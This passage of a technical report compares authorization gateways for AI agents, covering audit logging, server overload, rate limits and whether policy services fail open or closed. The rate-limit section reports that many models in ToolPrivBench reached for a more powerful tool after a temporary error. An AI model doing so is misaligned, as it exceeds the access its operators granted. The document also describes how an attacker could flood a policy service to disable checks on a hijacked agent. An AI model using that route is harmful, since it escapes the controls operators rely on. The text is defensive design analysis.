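The Open Agent Passport and Rajagopalan and Rao's system both return an answer before they finish writing the log. This saves the passport service about 9 ms a call, or 0.4 seconds over the task. But if the machine crashes before the entry is written, the agent may have disabled an account without leaving a record. CATP avoids this by waiting for the entry to be written to disk. Zhou did not time that wait separately, so it is unclear how much of the 85 ms it accounts for. For 140 disabled accounts, even the full 85 ms would add only 12 seconds, which is a reasonable delay for a complete record.

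### Overload and rate limits

A check that is fast for one agent can become slow when many agents use it. Yelisetty and colleagues sent increasing numbers of requests to one Cedar server:

| Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% of answers arrived within 15 ms |
| 1,200 | The median answer took just over a second |
| More than 1,400 | 10.5% of requests failed |

A 20% increase in traffic turned a barely noticeable delay into a long one. Beyond 1,400 requests a second, the median delay fell again, but only because failed requests returned quickly. A company that watches only the median could therefore mistake a failing server for a recovering one. It should also count failures, and add a second server well before the first reaches its limit.

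Rate limits cap the number of calls to stop a runaway or hijacked agent from doing too much too quickly, but they also slow legitimate work. Uchibeke's sample passport allows an agent 60 calls a minute. Under that limit, a clean-up agent that disables 140 accounts one by one would need at least two minutes, however fast each check was.

aiAuthZ refuses calls above its limit and does not put them in a queue, so the agent has to try again later. The refusal should say when. Otherwise the model may reach for a more powerful tool, as many models did in ToolPrivBench after a temporary error. A system that lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal, as AgentCap does, should also leave these refusals out, or an ordinary busy minute could cost the agent its write access.

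Kodathala's limits apply to each tool across a workspace, which several people and agents may share, so one agent's large job can use up a tool's allowance for everyone. Refused calls do not count towards the limit, so an attacker cannot exhaust it with forbidden requests, but a hijacked agent could still exhaust it with permitted ones. If a company runs several copies of the gateway, they need a shared counter, because three copies that each allow 60 calls a minute would together allow 180.

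### When the policy service is down

A policy service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The company has to decide in advance whether the system will refuse requests during those minutes (fail closed), which stops the agents' work, or allow them (fail open), which keeps the work going but removes the control.

Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause an outage, since flooding the policy service with requests could switch off the check and let them use a hijacked agent freely. The Open Agent Passport therefore refuses calls when the service is unavailable. Operators can change this setting while they develop or migrate a system, and the audit log records the change.

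ARCADE is a compromise, because an outage stops only the requests that depend on a Cedar rule. Yelisetty and colleagues tested this by cutting the connection, killing the server, corrupting its replies and overloading it, and none of these failures gave anyone extra access. But the requests that continue rely on the older and usually broader permissions, so a company that wants both safety and continuity has to keep those permissions narrow.

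CATP also fails closed if its policy is invalid, but lets the call through if it finds no policy at all. Accidentally deleting the policy file would therefore turn the control off without an error that users would notice. The company should have a separate program confirm that the file exists before any agent starts.

Running the check inside each agent's software, as Rajagopalan and Rao do, removes the central decision server from the path of every call. The software still gets its policies and keys from a central store. It needs its own copies to keep working when that store is down, so its answers can again be outdated unless the company limits the age of the copies.

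Failing closed is the obvious choice for the clean-up, because another hour's delay matters little when an account has been idle for 212 days. An agent that is shutting out an intruder has to act immediately, so it may need a closely monitored emergency account.

If every stopped agent retries at the same moment when an outage ends, the traffic could push the recovering server back past its limit. Each agent should wait a random period before it tries again.
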